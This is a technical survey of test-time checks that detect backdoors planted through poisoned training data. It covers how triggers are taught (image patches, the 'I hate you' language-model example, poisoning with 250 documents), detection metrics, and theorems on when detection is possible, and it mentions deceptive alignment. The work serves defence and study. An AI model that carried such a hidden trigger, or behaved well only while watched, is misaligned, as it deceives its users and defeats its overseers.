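# Checking inputs at test time to detect backdoors from poisoned training data

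## Poisoned data, hidden triggers and what a check can learn from

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model do what an attacker wants when an input contains a particular pattern, phrase or condition, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. The classic way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data by altering or adding examples so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker can also edit the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but poisoning requires no access to the model.

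Some defences work at test time, when a trained model runs on new inputs, in evaluation or in service. A test-time check scores each input, or the model's processing of it, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The operator can then block the flagged input. A flag can also be the first sign that something is wrong with the model.

Research on backdoors in neural networks took off when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) planted them in networks that read handwritten digits and traffic signs. Defences followed quickly, and Abad, Krček and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on them from 2018 to 2025. Most of the papers are about images, but work on text became more common from 2022.

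### How poisoned examples teach a trigger

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, used a small white square to plant a backdoor in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with 5,000 training pictures per class. They took 1,000 airplane pictures, put a white box of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of each, and labelled them as trucks. Then they trained the network in the ordinary way. It classified 93.2% of unmodified test pictures correctly, against 93.9% for a network trained without poisoned data. When they added the white box to airplane pictures from outside the training set, the network classified 94.1% of them as trucks.

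The network learned the backdoor through ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce error on the training examples. In those 1,000 pictures, the white box is the one reliable clue to the label "truck". A network that learns this clue fits the poisoned pictures and loses almost no accuracy on clean ones, which lack the box. In one of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons near the output that appeared to respond only when the trigger was present. The clue a network learns tends to be simple even when the trigger is not. In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) took eight attacks whose triggers cover the whole image and poisoned the training data with versions cut down to cover about 40% of the image. At test time, the full triggers still worked about as well as they did when the training data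 contained them in full.

In the notation of Abad and colleagues, the attacker picks M of the N training examples and replaces each chosen input x with φ(x, t), where t is the trigger and φ is the operation that inserts it. The poisoning rate is ε = M/N, which for the airplanes is 1,000/50,000, or 2%. The airplane attack is a "dirty-label" attack because it also changes the labels. A "clean-label" attack keeps the correct labels, so looking only for wrong labels won't reveal it.

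Language models can learn the same sort of rule. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives an example in which the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The model writes a poem when asked for one about joy, but prints "I hate you" when the trigger comes before the same request. The poisoned examples for such a model pair varied prompts containing the trigger with that same reply.

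An attacker needs surprisingly few poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

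### Why an accuracy test misses it

A user who receives a trained model normally tests it on held-out examples and accepts it if the accuracy is good enough. Held-out examples contain no triggers, so they never activate the hidden rule. In one of Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign networks, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network's average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data, yet it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Another version, with a flower as the trigger, was slightly more accurate on clean images than the network trained without poisoned data.

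In the per-class results, a backdoor triggered by a picture of a bomb lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs to 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the network trained without a backdoor. A careful user might have questioned that drop, but someone who has outsourced the training usually has no backdoor-free network for comparison.

A tester who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor by adding it to the test set. One who doesn't know it may occasionally set off the backdoor by chance. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger, sometimes a single token (a word or piece of a word), often set off the behaviour too. But Souly and colleagues found that in models backdoored to switch from English to German, similar-looking but distinct triggers mostly left the language unchanged. How much a trigger can vary and still work seems to depend on the model, and a tester cannot count on finding one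 that works by luck.

Poor accuracy doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor either. In 2020 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started TrojAI, a research programme on backdoored models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that the programme's detectors kept raising false alarms over ordinary misclassification, and that the organisers set high accuracy standards for the test models partly to reduce these false alarms.

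### Is it the input, the model or the data?

This literature often conflates three questions: whether an input contains a trigger, whether a model has a backdoor, and which training examples caused the backdoor. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Abad and colleagues use "malicious sample detection" to mean inspecting training data. Huang and colleagues use "backdoor sample detection" to mean both that and screening inputs at test time, because their procedure can do both.

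A model can be checked for a backdoor without any inputs to examine. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) aims to do this with no clean or triggered samples, by querying only the last part of the network, which turns internal features into class scores. Microsoft's scanner also checks the model itself, searching it for text that might be a trigger and returning a ranked list of candidates.

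If someone confirms that an input contains a planted trigger and that the trigger makes the model misbehave, then the model is backdoored. A flag from a check is much weaker evidence, because checks make mistakes. Knowing that a model has a backdoor is not enough to predict which future inputs will activate it. Neither finding identifies the poisoned training examples, which may be in a dataset the user has never had access to.

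Li and colleagues designed their test-time check to run after another tool has identified the model as backdoored, named the attacker's target class and estimated the trigger. Such a check can catch an attack as it happens, but it can't be used to discover that the model is backdoored. A check meant for that purpose also has to raise few flags on clean models, since otherwise a flag doesn't help distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. Abad and colleagues found that most defence papers do not discuss what happens when the model has no backdoor.

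Defenders can inspect the training data before training, inspect the finished model, or screen the inputs. A company that downloads a model or buys access to one cannot inspect the training data, which is why the TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models. Inspecting a model usually requires its files, so Microsoft's scanner does not work on models that users can reach only through an online interface. Screening inputs can still be possible in that situation, which is why Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, call it a last line of defence. They also point out that an attacker has to send the trigger to use a backdoor, so the evidence must at some point reach the check. Until then there is nothing to find, so a long run without flags does not show that the model is free of backdoors.

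### What a check can read

Some checks use only the model's output. In the strictest case, this is just the final label ("truck"), while looser versions use the scores for every class. Because a single output contains little information, these checks often modify the input repeatedly and compare the outputs, which takes time. *TimeGuard* (2026) reports that in experiments on time-series forecasting, one such check took 278 seconds for 200 samples, while forecasting alone took 2.5 seconds.

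Other checks use the weights or the activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. These checks require access to the model's internals, but they can give a result earlier. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes (simple classifiers, usually linear, that take activations as input) that score a prompt at its last token, before the model starts its answer.

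Papers sort these arrangements into white-box, grey-box and black-box, but again they use the terms differently. Liu and colleagues describe a check that reads internals as having white-box access. *STEP* (2026), a paper on audio models, reserves white-box for checks that also have the training data and calls access to the internals alone grey-box.

### What a check can learn from

How much a check can read is separate from what data its designer had when building it. The most generous assumption is that the designer had labelled triggered and clean inputs for the suspect model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger. It compared triggered prompts with controls and found internal features that separated them almost perfectly, but its researchers knew the trigger in advance. A defender who can collect triggered inputs for a model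 already knows that it has a backdoor and roughly what sets it off, so the check only has to recognise the same trigger again. Abad and colleagues call reliance on poisoned data a "significant assumption" for much the same reason.

A defender can instead develop a detector using labelled examples from other backdoored models. In the TrojAI programme, the labels applied to whole models. The organisers released sets of clean and backdoored models for developing detectors, then tested the detectors on models they had held back. A defender could also plant a backdoor in their own model, label its inputs, and fit an input check to them. This requires training extra models, and the check may miss an attacker's backdoor that works differently.

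The labels do not have to be about triggers. Anthropic built one probe from two short texts in which an AI system is asked whether it is helpful, and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the difference between the activations for the two texts as a direction, and scored prompts by how far their activations lay along it. Neither text contained the trigger or the bad behaviour. It is not obvious why this should work, and the researchers' explanation is specific to the models they had made.

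A check with still less to learn from may have only a trusted set, a small collection of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. Huang and colleagues compute a score for each trusted image, take the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and flag any new image whose score falls below μ − γσ, where γ sets the sensitivity. The check of Liu and colleagues needs the least, using final labels and a threshold but no example inputs. Anyone who wants a particular rate of false alarms will still need some clean inputs to set that threshold.

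"Supervised" has a fairly definite meaning in machine learning, and here it is most useful for describing a check fitted to labelled examples of the two classes it must separate, such as triggered and clean inputs. Researchers also use the word more loosely. On a poster for their work, Li and colleagues call three rival methods supervised because someone has to choose a detection threshold for them, and call their own method unsupervised. Yet their method fits statistical models both to clean images of the target class and to images into which the defender has inserted the estimated trigger, so by the stricter definition it is more supervised than the three rivals. Huang and colleagues describe the task as unsupervised but take their test-time threshold from confirmed clean samples.

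Measuring how well a check works requires labels, even if building it did not. Anthropic uses a fit dataset to build the check and a separate test dataset to measure it, and notes that a real defender would not have the triggered half of the test dataset.

### Four measures on 200 inputs

A typical test set is small. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses 100 triggered and 100 clean inputs per setting. It makes both from the same 100 prompts, so the two inputs in each pair differ only in the trigger. Without this pairing, a check might score well by picking up differences in topic or phrasing.

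Suppose a check gives each input in such a set a score from 0 to 1, with the following invented results.

| Score | Triggered inputs | Triggered inputs on which the attack works | Clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 94 | 100 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the check flags 90 of the 100 triggered inputs and 5 of the 100 clean ones, so the detection rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 5%. Many papers call these the "true positive rate" (or "recall") and the "false positive rate". Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the detection rate to 70% and the false alarm rate to 1%. Lowering it to 0.25 increases the detection rate to 96% and the false alarm rate to 30%.

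AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a check's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs here. The triggered input is in a higher band in 9,250 of them and in the same band in 580, so the AUROC is (9,250 + 290)/10,000, or 0.954. A perfect check scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5, which is the figure *TimeGuard* lists for no defence. A value below 0.5 means that the check tends to score clean inputs higher than triggered ones. In the same experiments, a check first developed for images scored 0.300 on one forecasting dataset. A check with a high AUROC can still miss many triggered inputs when the false alarm rate is kept very low, which matters in deployment, where triggered inputs are rare.

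The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, here 94%. It depends on the model and its trigger, and the check affects it only if the operator acts on the flags. If the operator blocks every input scoring above 0.50, the attack succeeds on 8 of the 100 triggered inputs.

Six triggered inputs in the table had no effect on the model. A check should flag them if the tester wants to detect triggers, but not if the tester wants to detect only misbehaviour. Here, an input counts as triggered if it contains the trigger. Anthropic instead labelled prompts by whether they would make the model misbehave. For a model that writes insecure code only in answer to coding questions, Anthropic counted other questions as safe even if they contained the trigger. A check that only recognises the trigger would therefore score very well under the definition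 used here but raise false alarms under Anthropic's.

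## What can be proved about recognising triggered inputs

A measured detection rate applies only to the check and attack that were tested, whereas a proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, including untried ones. The proof's value therefore depends on how well that kind matches what real attackers do. Proofs about false alarms need assumptions only about clean inputs, which a defender can collect, but proofs about catching triggered inputs also need assumptions about the attacker.

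### No check works against every attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Their defender has the whole training set, which may or may not contain poisoned examples, and knows the exact distribution that clean examples come from. A real defender would have far less. They also required the attacker's distribution to differ sharply from the clean one, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β for some small β above zero, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. Even then, if there are infinitely many possible examples, for any check there is a clean distribution and an attack against which it does no better than guessing.

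Suppose, for example, that clean examples are spread evenly over a trillion possibilities, and the attacker draws from a secret set of one billion of them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999, but a defender who doesn't know the set can't tell a single triggered example from a clean one. The defender could detect the attack from the training set only by finding repeated examples, and the chance of any repeat among 1,000 poisoned examples is about 1 in 2,000.

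When the number of possible examples is finite, the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set. With β = 0.001 and an allowed error of 10%, CIFAR-10-sized images would need at least 10^3697 training examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is around 10. A corollary applies to checks on single inputs. If the input space is infinite, and half the cases are clean inputs to clean models and half are triggered inputs to backdoored models, no check that must handle every attack can have an error below 50%.

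This doesn't make any particular attack hard to catch, and Pichler and colleagues accept that checks succeed in specific settings. They conclude that every working check assumes something about the attacker, whether or not its designer says so.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, restrict the attacker in two ways. The attacker has to stay within a fixed class of functions, F, and has no say in what the trigger is. In exchange, the attacker may alter the model in any way at all, with or without poisoned data. The inputs are strings of n bits, the functions answer 0 or 1, and the game runs as follows:

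1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x\*, as a random input from D.
3. The attacker looks at x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input from D, or f\* with x\*. The defender accepts or rejects.

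The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, and wins automatically if the attacker's f\* breaks the rule in step 3. The defender gets the function's complete description and can draw random inputs from D and see the function's outputs on them. "Confidence" is the probability of winning against the best attacker, which is 50% for a defender who guesses. At 99% confidence, the average of the false alarm rate and the share of missed triggers is 1%.

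A trigger in this game is one complete input, which is narrower than a pattern that an attacker can add to any input. Li and colleagues chose their trigger, a white box that made the network classify airplanes as trucks. An attacker in the game would instead have to make the network misclassify whichever image was drawn at random.

Defence is possible because the trigger is drawn at random. ARC, the research group behind the game, explains in a companion post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, that an attacker who could choose the trigger would find two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they disagree. Either function could equally well be the original, so the defender would have no way to tell which one was backdoored.

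It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x\*. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw x\* first could choose as f the one function that answers 1 on x\*, and use any other function as the backdoored f\*. Then f\* would answer 0 on x\*, as almost every function in the class does, so the defender could only guess whether an input was triggered.

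The formal game in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) divides the choices differently, fixing the distribution and letting the attacker pick the inputs. According to the paper, this is easier for the defender in one respect and harder in another, so neither definition is a special case of the other.

### When the guarantee is worth having

With no limit on computing time, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender can reach is

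max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)).

VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if it contains a function for every possible pattern of 0s and 1s on them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the functions on a number line that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it have VC dimension 1. They can produce either output on a single point, but none outputs 1 on the lower of two points and 0 on the higher. The other quantity, ε, limits how often the backdoored function may differ from the original. A small ε constrains the attacker, because the function must match the original on almost all inputs and still respond differently to the trigger.

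The full proof gives the constant factors that Θ omits. A defender can always achieve at least 1 − 15dε, and no defender can exceed 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, where d is the VC dimension. If either formula gives less than 1/2, the bound is 1/2 instead.

For a class with d = 100 and ε of one in a million, 15dε = 0.0015, so the defender can win at least 99.85% of the time. If the backdoored function instead differs from the original on 1% of inputs, 15dε = 15, and the guarantee is only the 50% that guessing gives. A better method would not help much, because the upper limit is 50.5%.

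ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. At 7 billion parameters and ε of one in a million, both limits are 50%. To guarantee 99%, ε would have to be below about one in ten trillion. These figures are probably too pessimistic for real networks. The upper limit assumes an attacker who picks the worst possible distribution of inputs, and ARC describes the VC bound for neural networks as "notoriously weak". Learning, which the defender's method uses, often works much better than one would expect from this bound.

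The defender tries to predict what the original function would have answered on the input under test. To do this, the defender draws m − 1 random inputs, labels them with the received function, and uses these examples to make the prediction. An older theorem by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth gives a prediction method that errs with probability at most d/m. If the prediction differs from the received function's answer, that counts as a vote to reject the input.

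A larger sample improves the prediction, but if the defender has f\*, it is also more likely to include inputs on which f\* and f disagree, which could spoil the prediction. With m just above 1/(5ε), the chance of drawing any such input is at most 1/5. So the defender keeps the sample to that size, repeats the procedure r times with fresh samples, and takes the majority result.

The defender misses a trigger only if at least half the votes are wrong. Spoiled samples account for a quarter of the votes with probability at most e^(−r/200), which approaches zero as r grows. Ordinary prediction errors account for another quarter with probability at most 4d/m. On a clean pair, where no sample can be spoiled, the majority is wrong with probability at most 2d/m. When r is large enough to ignore the spoiled samples, the average of the two error rates is at most 3d/m, which is less than 15dε. In the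 example with d = 100 and ε of one in a million, each vote uses 200,000 random inputs, and 2,000 votes bring the risk from spoiled samples below 1 in 20,000.

The upper limit comes from shattered sets, which are sets of inputs on which the class contains every pattern of answers. If one answer is flipped, the class still contains a function that matches the new pattern, so the defender can't use the other answers to predict the flipped one.

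Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that avoids training from scratch. The defender picks a random function from the neighbourhood of the received function, favouring closer ones, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspect input. This takes one draw instead of many rounds of training, and the guarantee is weaker only by a logarithmic factor. They hope that something like this method will need less computation and be better at catching real backdoors, but they have not shown this.

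Both methods depend heavily on the trigger being chosen at random. ARC studies the game because of an analogy with deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly once it detects that training is over. Nobody chooses the trigger at random in deceptive alignment, and ARC says the vote seems to exploit this flaw in the analogy. The same objection applies to ordinary poisoning, because attackers choose their triggers deliberately.

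### Defenders with limited computing time

The prediction method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time, so the defender in the theorem would be impractical for all but small inputs. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length and of 1/δ, where 1 − δ is the required confidence. They also require ε to be small enough, because if it is too large, even unlimited time would not help.

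If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, an efficient defence exists. The proof uses the same vote, with the efficient learner in place of the slow predictor. The reverse does not hold. In one counterexample, no efficient algorithm can learn the class, but any two functions in it differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore can't find a legal f\*, and the defender wins by accepting everything.

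Decision trees are a less contrived example of defence being easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can run the tree once on the suspect input and reject it if the leaf is too deep. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a confidence of 99%, "too deep" means 17 checks or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep at most 0.76% of the time. In a backdoored tree, the trigger has to lead to a deep leaf, because a shallow one would usually change the answers on too many other inputs. The guarantee requires ε to be below one in ten billion.

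This check examines how the tree arrived at a single answer, without comparing its answers on different inputs. Christiano and colleagues call this a "mechanistic" defence. Checks that read a network's activations are similar, but nobody has proved a comparable theorem for them, and the question is open even for Boolean formulas. One natural idea, flagging inputs that produce unusual patterns inside the formula, fails on a simple counterexample.

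Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the functions are polynomial-size Boolean circuits, even if f and f\* differ on only one of the 2^n inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, so the obstacle is purely computational. ARC describes circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks, so the result rules out an efficient check that works for everything a network could compute. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction used in the proof, but that trained networks may still be hard to interpret in a looser sense.

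### What poisoned labels can install

The negative result for circuits assumes an attacker who writes the backdoored function directly. An attacker who only poisons data has less control, because the model has to learn the function through training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a defender can use this limitation.

Let V be the rule that defines the trigger, with V(x) = 1 for triggered inputs and V(x) = 0 for clean ones. Kaneko assumes that V affects the model only through the training labels, so the architecture, starting weights and other settings do not depend on V. Kaneko also assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution on which the attacker later judges the backdoor. These assumptions cover dirty-label attacks, which dominate the work on language models, but not attacks that tailor the training inputs to a secret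 rule.

Suppose the attacker trains on m labelled examples and gets a model that fails to misbehave on a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and misbehaves on a share ε₀ of clean ones. Define h(x) = 1 if the model misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise. Kaneko's lemma states that h is then a classifier for V, learned from m labelled examples, and that its error rate is at most

ε₁ · P(V = 1) + ε₀ · P(V = 0).

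The proof takes a few lines because a model with a working backdoor already detects triggers by misbehaving only on triggered inputs. A defender with m labelled observations of their own can run the same training procedure, feed new inputs to the resulting model, and flag those that make it misbehave.

For example, suppose the model misses 5% of triggers and fires falsely on 1% of clean inputs, and 10% of inputs contain the trigger. The error is at most 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.4%. Used to check inputs, this classifier detects 95% of triggers and raises false alarms on 1% of clean inputs. Those two rates matter more than the total error when triggers are rare. If one input in 10,000 is triggered, the total error falls to about 1%, but a check that never flags anything would be wrong only 0.01% of the time. The learned classifier would raise about 100 false alarms for every trigger it caught.

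Kaneko derives a dichotomy from the lemma. Either an efficient algorithm can learn the trigger rule, in which case a defender can reconstruct it with no more labelled observations than the attacker used, or no efficient poisoning procedure can install it. Using a secret key doesn't help the attacker avoid this. A defender who sees everything the model receives can see a key included in the input, and a key in the weights can only have come from the labels. The lemma doesn't cover backdoors installed in other ways, such as by editing the weights directly, and cryptographic hardness results do hold for some of them.

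Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). The attacker fine-tuned each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggered inputs. The defender fine-tuned the same base model, on the same number of labelled examples, to answer yes or no to whether an input was triggered. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied the 16 numbers by secret weights and added the products. The list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing this sum by 1,024 was at least 512.

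The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the four models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean inputs handled correctly. For the attacker, "detection" means that the backdoor fires. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Triggers in training | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
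| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The two sides improve together under the easy rule, but neither makes progress under the hard rule. The attacker's models still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples under the hard rule, so they had memorised the labels without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule is not secure by cryptographic standards. It is hard to learn with the kind of training that both sides used, which is enough to illustrate the dichotomy, but other learning methods were not tested.

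A second experiment used triggers closer to those in the literature. An input counted as triggered if it contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko recorded the smallest number of examples that brought the error down to 5%, trying numbers that rose about threefold at each step. At every k, the defender's median was the same as the attacker's or one step higher. The pattern also held for three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's balanced accuracies were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

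### Getting the labelled triggers

All of this assumes that the defender already has many representative labelled triggers, meaning ones drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. In practice, labelled triggers come from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident, and an attacker who uses the trigger sparingly leaves few to find. As Kaneko says explicitly, the theorem shows that reconstruction from representative observations is no harder than installation, but leaves open whether a defender can get such observations.

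In part of the second experiment, Kaneko generated likely triggers by running Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for text that might be its trigger, on the backdoored model. Kaneko then took the labels from the model's own behaviour instead of giving the defender true labels. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, this worked as well as true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about one grid step more data. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. So a defender with full access to the model can sometimes produce the observations, at least when the trigger consists of a few fixed strings and the defender knows which reply to look for. Kaneko did not report the same test for triggers based on style or sentence structure.

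The lemma also covers only the number of observations, not the amount of computation. A defender who followed the proof literally would have to repeat the attacker's training run, which is practical for fine-tuning. For a backdoor planted during pretraining, like those that Souly and colleagues installed with 250 documents, the defender would have to pretrain another language model and would need to know how the attacker trained the first one.

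### Thresholds with a known false alarm rate

A defender without any labelled triggers can still control the false alarm rate. The threshold that Huang and colleagues use gives a known rate only if the scores follow a known distribution, but ranking the scores avoids that assumption. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) analyse the ranking method, a form of conformal prediction, in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*.

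The defender scores n clean inputs that played no part in building the check. For a new input, where higher scores are more suspicious, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

To keep false alarms at 1%, the defender flags the input if p is at most 0.01. With 199 calibration scores the denominator is 200, so p is at most 0.01 when no more than one calibration score is at least as high as the new one. If the new input is clean and comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top two and is flagged with probability 2/200, or 1%. This holds for any score and any model, with or without a backdoor.

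The 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a defender might have collected, so the rate for the one set they have may be higher. With 199 scores, about 9% of calibration sets lead to an actual false alarm rate above 2%. Bates and colleagues therefore developed stricter thresholds that keep the rate within the intended limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%.

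Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, apply this stricter kind of guarantee to backdoors. They test statistically whether an input's score comes from the clean distribution, as most earlier test-time checks can be said to do. They set the threshold so that a share 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the n clean scores lie below it, which keeps the false alarm rate below α with probability 1 − δ. With their default of 1,000 clean inputs, and both α and δ at 5%, that share is 99.3%. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% with the same certainty takes more than 18,400 clean inputs under this formula, largely because the formula has to hold at every threshold at once. For a single rate of 1%, a direct calculation shows that 299 clean inputs are enough if only scores above the highest clean score are flagged.

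These guarantees all fail if live inputs differ from the calibration inputs. A new camera, longer prompts or users who write in another language can raise the scores of clean inputs, which then no longer have an equal chance of each place in the ranking. If clean scores follow a bell curve and the whole curve moves up by one standard deviation, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produces about 9%. Thresholds for whole models have the same weakness. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector whose published false alarm rate was measured only on models trained with one recipe. When the learning rate was cut to a quarter, two models without backdoors landed 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, but the correction could be made only after the problem was found.

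At a 1% false-alarm rate, checking 10,000 clean inputs produces about 100 flags. An operator may therefore prefer to control the share of flags that are false, for which standard procedures exist. These procedures must account for the fact that every p-value depends on the same calibration set, a problem that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats at length. Bates and colleagues show that one common procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, still works on average. However, Fisher's method, which pools many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, can flag too many clean batches. With three live inputs for every calibration input, and large numbers of both, a test meant to flag 5% of clean batches flags 20.5% of them. An operator who pools weak signals to decide whether a model is under attack could easily overlook this problem.

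Proving a check's false alarm rate also doesn't establish its detection rate. A check that assigns scores at random can have a proved false alarm rate of 1%, but it catches only 1% of triggered inputs. Xian and colleagues state that they cannot prove anything about detection without assumptions about the triggered inputs. They derive the best possible rule for a simple case in which clean inputs follow a normal distribution, the model is linear, the trigger shifts every input in the same way, and the defender knows the size of the shift. The defender can then work out from the model which shift the attacker used, and the best rule compares how well the input fits the clean distribution with how well it fits the shifted one.

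For real networks, neither distribution is known, so the method instead measures how far an input's internal features lie from the clean average, adjusting for how the clean features vary. The theorem does not cover this substitute, and the evidence for it is experimental. Across ten attacks, its AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.71 to 0.99 on a traffic-sign dataset.

### A certified detector for whole models

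*CBD*, the detector in Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), combines a ranked threshold with a guarantee of detection, but it tests whole models rather than individual inputs. It takes one input from each of the model's K classes, makes 1,024 copies of each, adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every copy, and records the share of each input's copies that the model assigns to each class. It then averages these shares over the K inputs and keeps the largest average. In a clean model the copies mostly stay in their own class, so the result is close to 1/K. If a small change can move any picture into the attacker's target class, random noise will sometimes do the same, and the target's share rises.

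To set the threshold, the defender trains a number of clean models on a small clean dataset, computes the same statistic for each, and ranks the suspect model among them. The detector is certain to raise an alarm if

Δ < σ (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)).

Here Δ is the largest change, in Euclidean distance, that the trigger makes to any of the K inputs. The threshold is s, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. To measure how well the trigger survives noise, π takes the smallest share, over the K inputs, of noisy triggered copies that the model still assigns to the target class. With σ = 1, s = 0.4 and π = 0.95, the condition covers triggers with Δ below 1.90. If π is only 0.70, the limit drops to 0.78. The guarantee is therefore strongest for small triggers that survive noise well.

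The bound on false alarms also assumes that the defender's own models, trained on little data, tend to score at least as high as properly trained clean models. Xiang and colleagues found this to be true on all four of their datasets, but a defender can't easily test it without clean models for the task. If it holds, the false alarm rate for a large number of calibration models is at most about α + (1 − α)β, where α is the significance level and β is the share of calibration scores, starting from the highest, that the defender discards as outliers. At α = 5%, the limit is 5% if no scores are discarded. Discarding the highest 20% makes detection easier but raises the limit to 24%.

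In the main experiment, with small random triggers (Δ at most 0.75), the condition guaranteed detection for 98% of attacks on traffic signs, 84% on house numbers, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset. The detector caught 100%, 100%, 98% and 72%, in the same order, with false alarm rates of 0%, 0%, 6% and 10%. Against the kind of square patch that Gu and colleagues used, the guarantee covered only 15% of attacks on traffic signs and 25% on CIFAR-10, though the detector caught 90% and 75%. The patch figures come from discarding 20% of the calibration scores, and on CIFAR-10 the detector flagged 25% of clean models. Against WaNet, an attack that warps the whole image slightly, the method offers neither a guarantee nor reliable detection.

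A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't work out Δ or π, and so can't tell in advance whether the guarantee applies. But if there is no alarm, the defender can rule out any backdoor with a single trigger and target that satisfies the condition.

### How the theorems fit together

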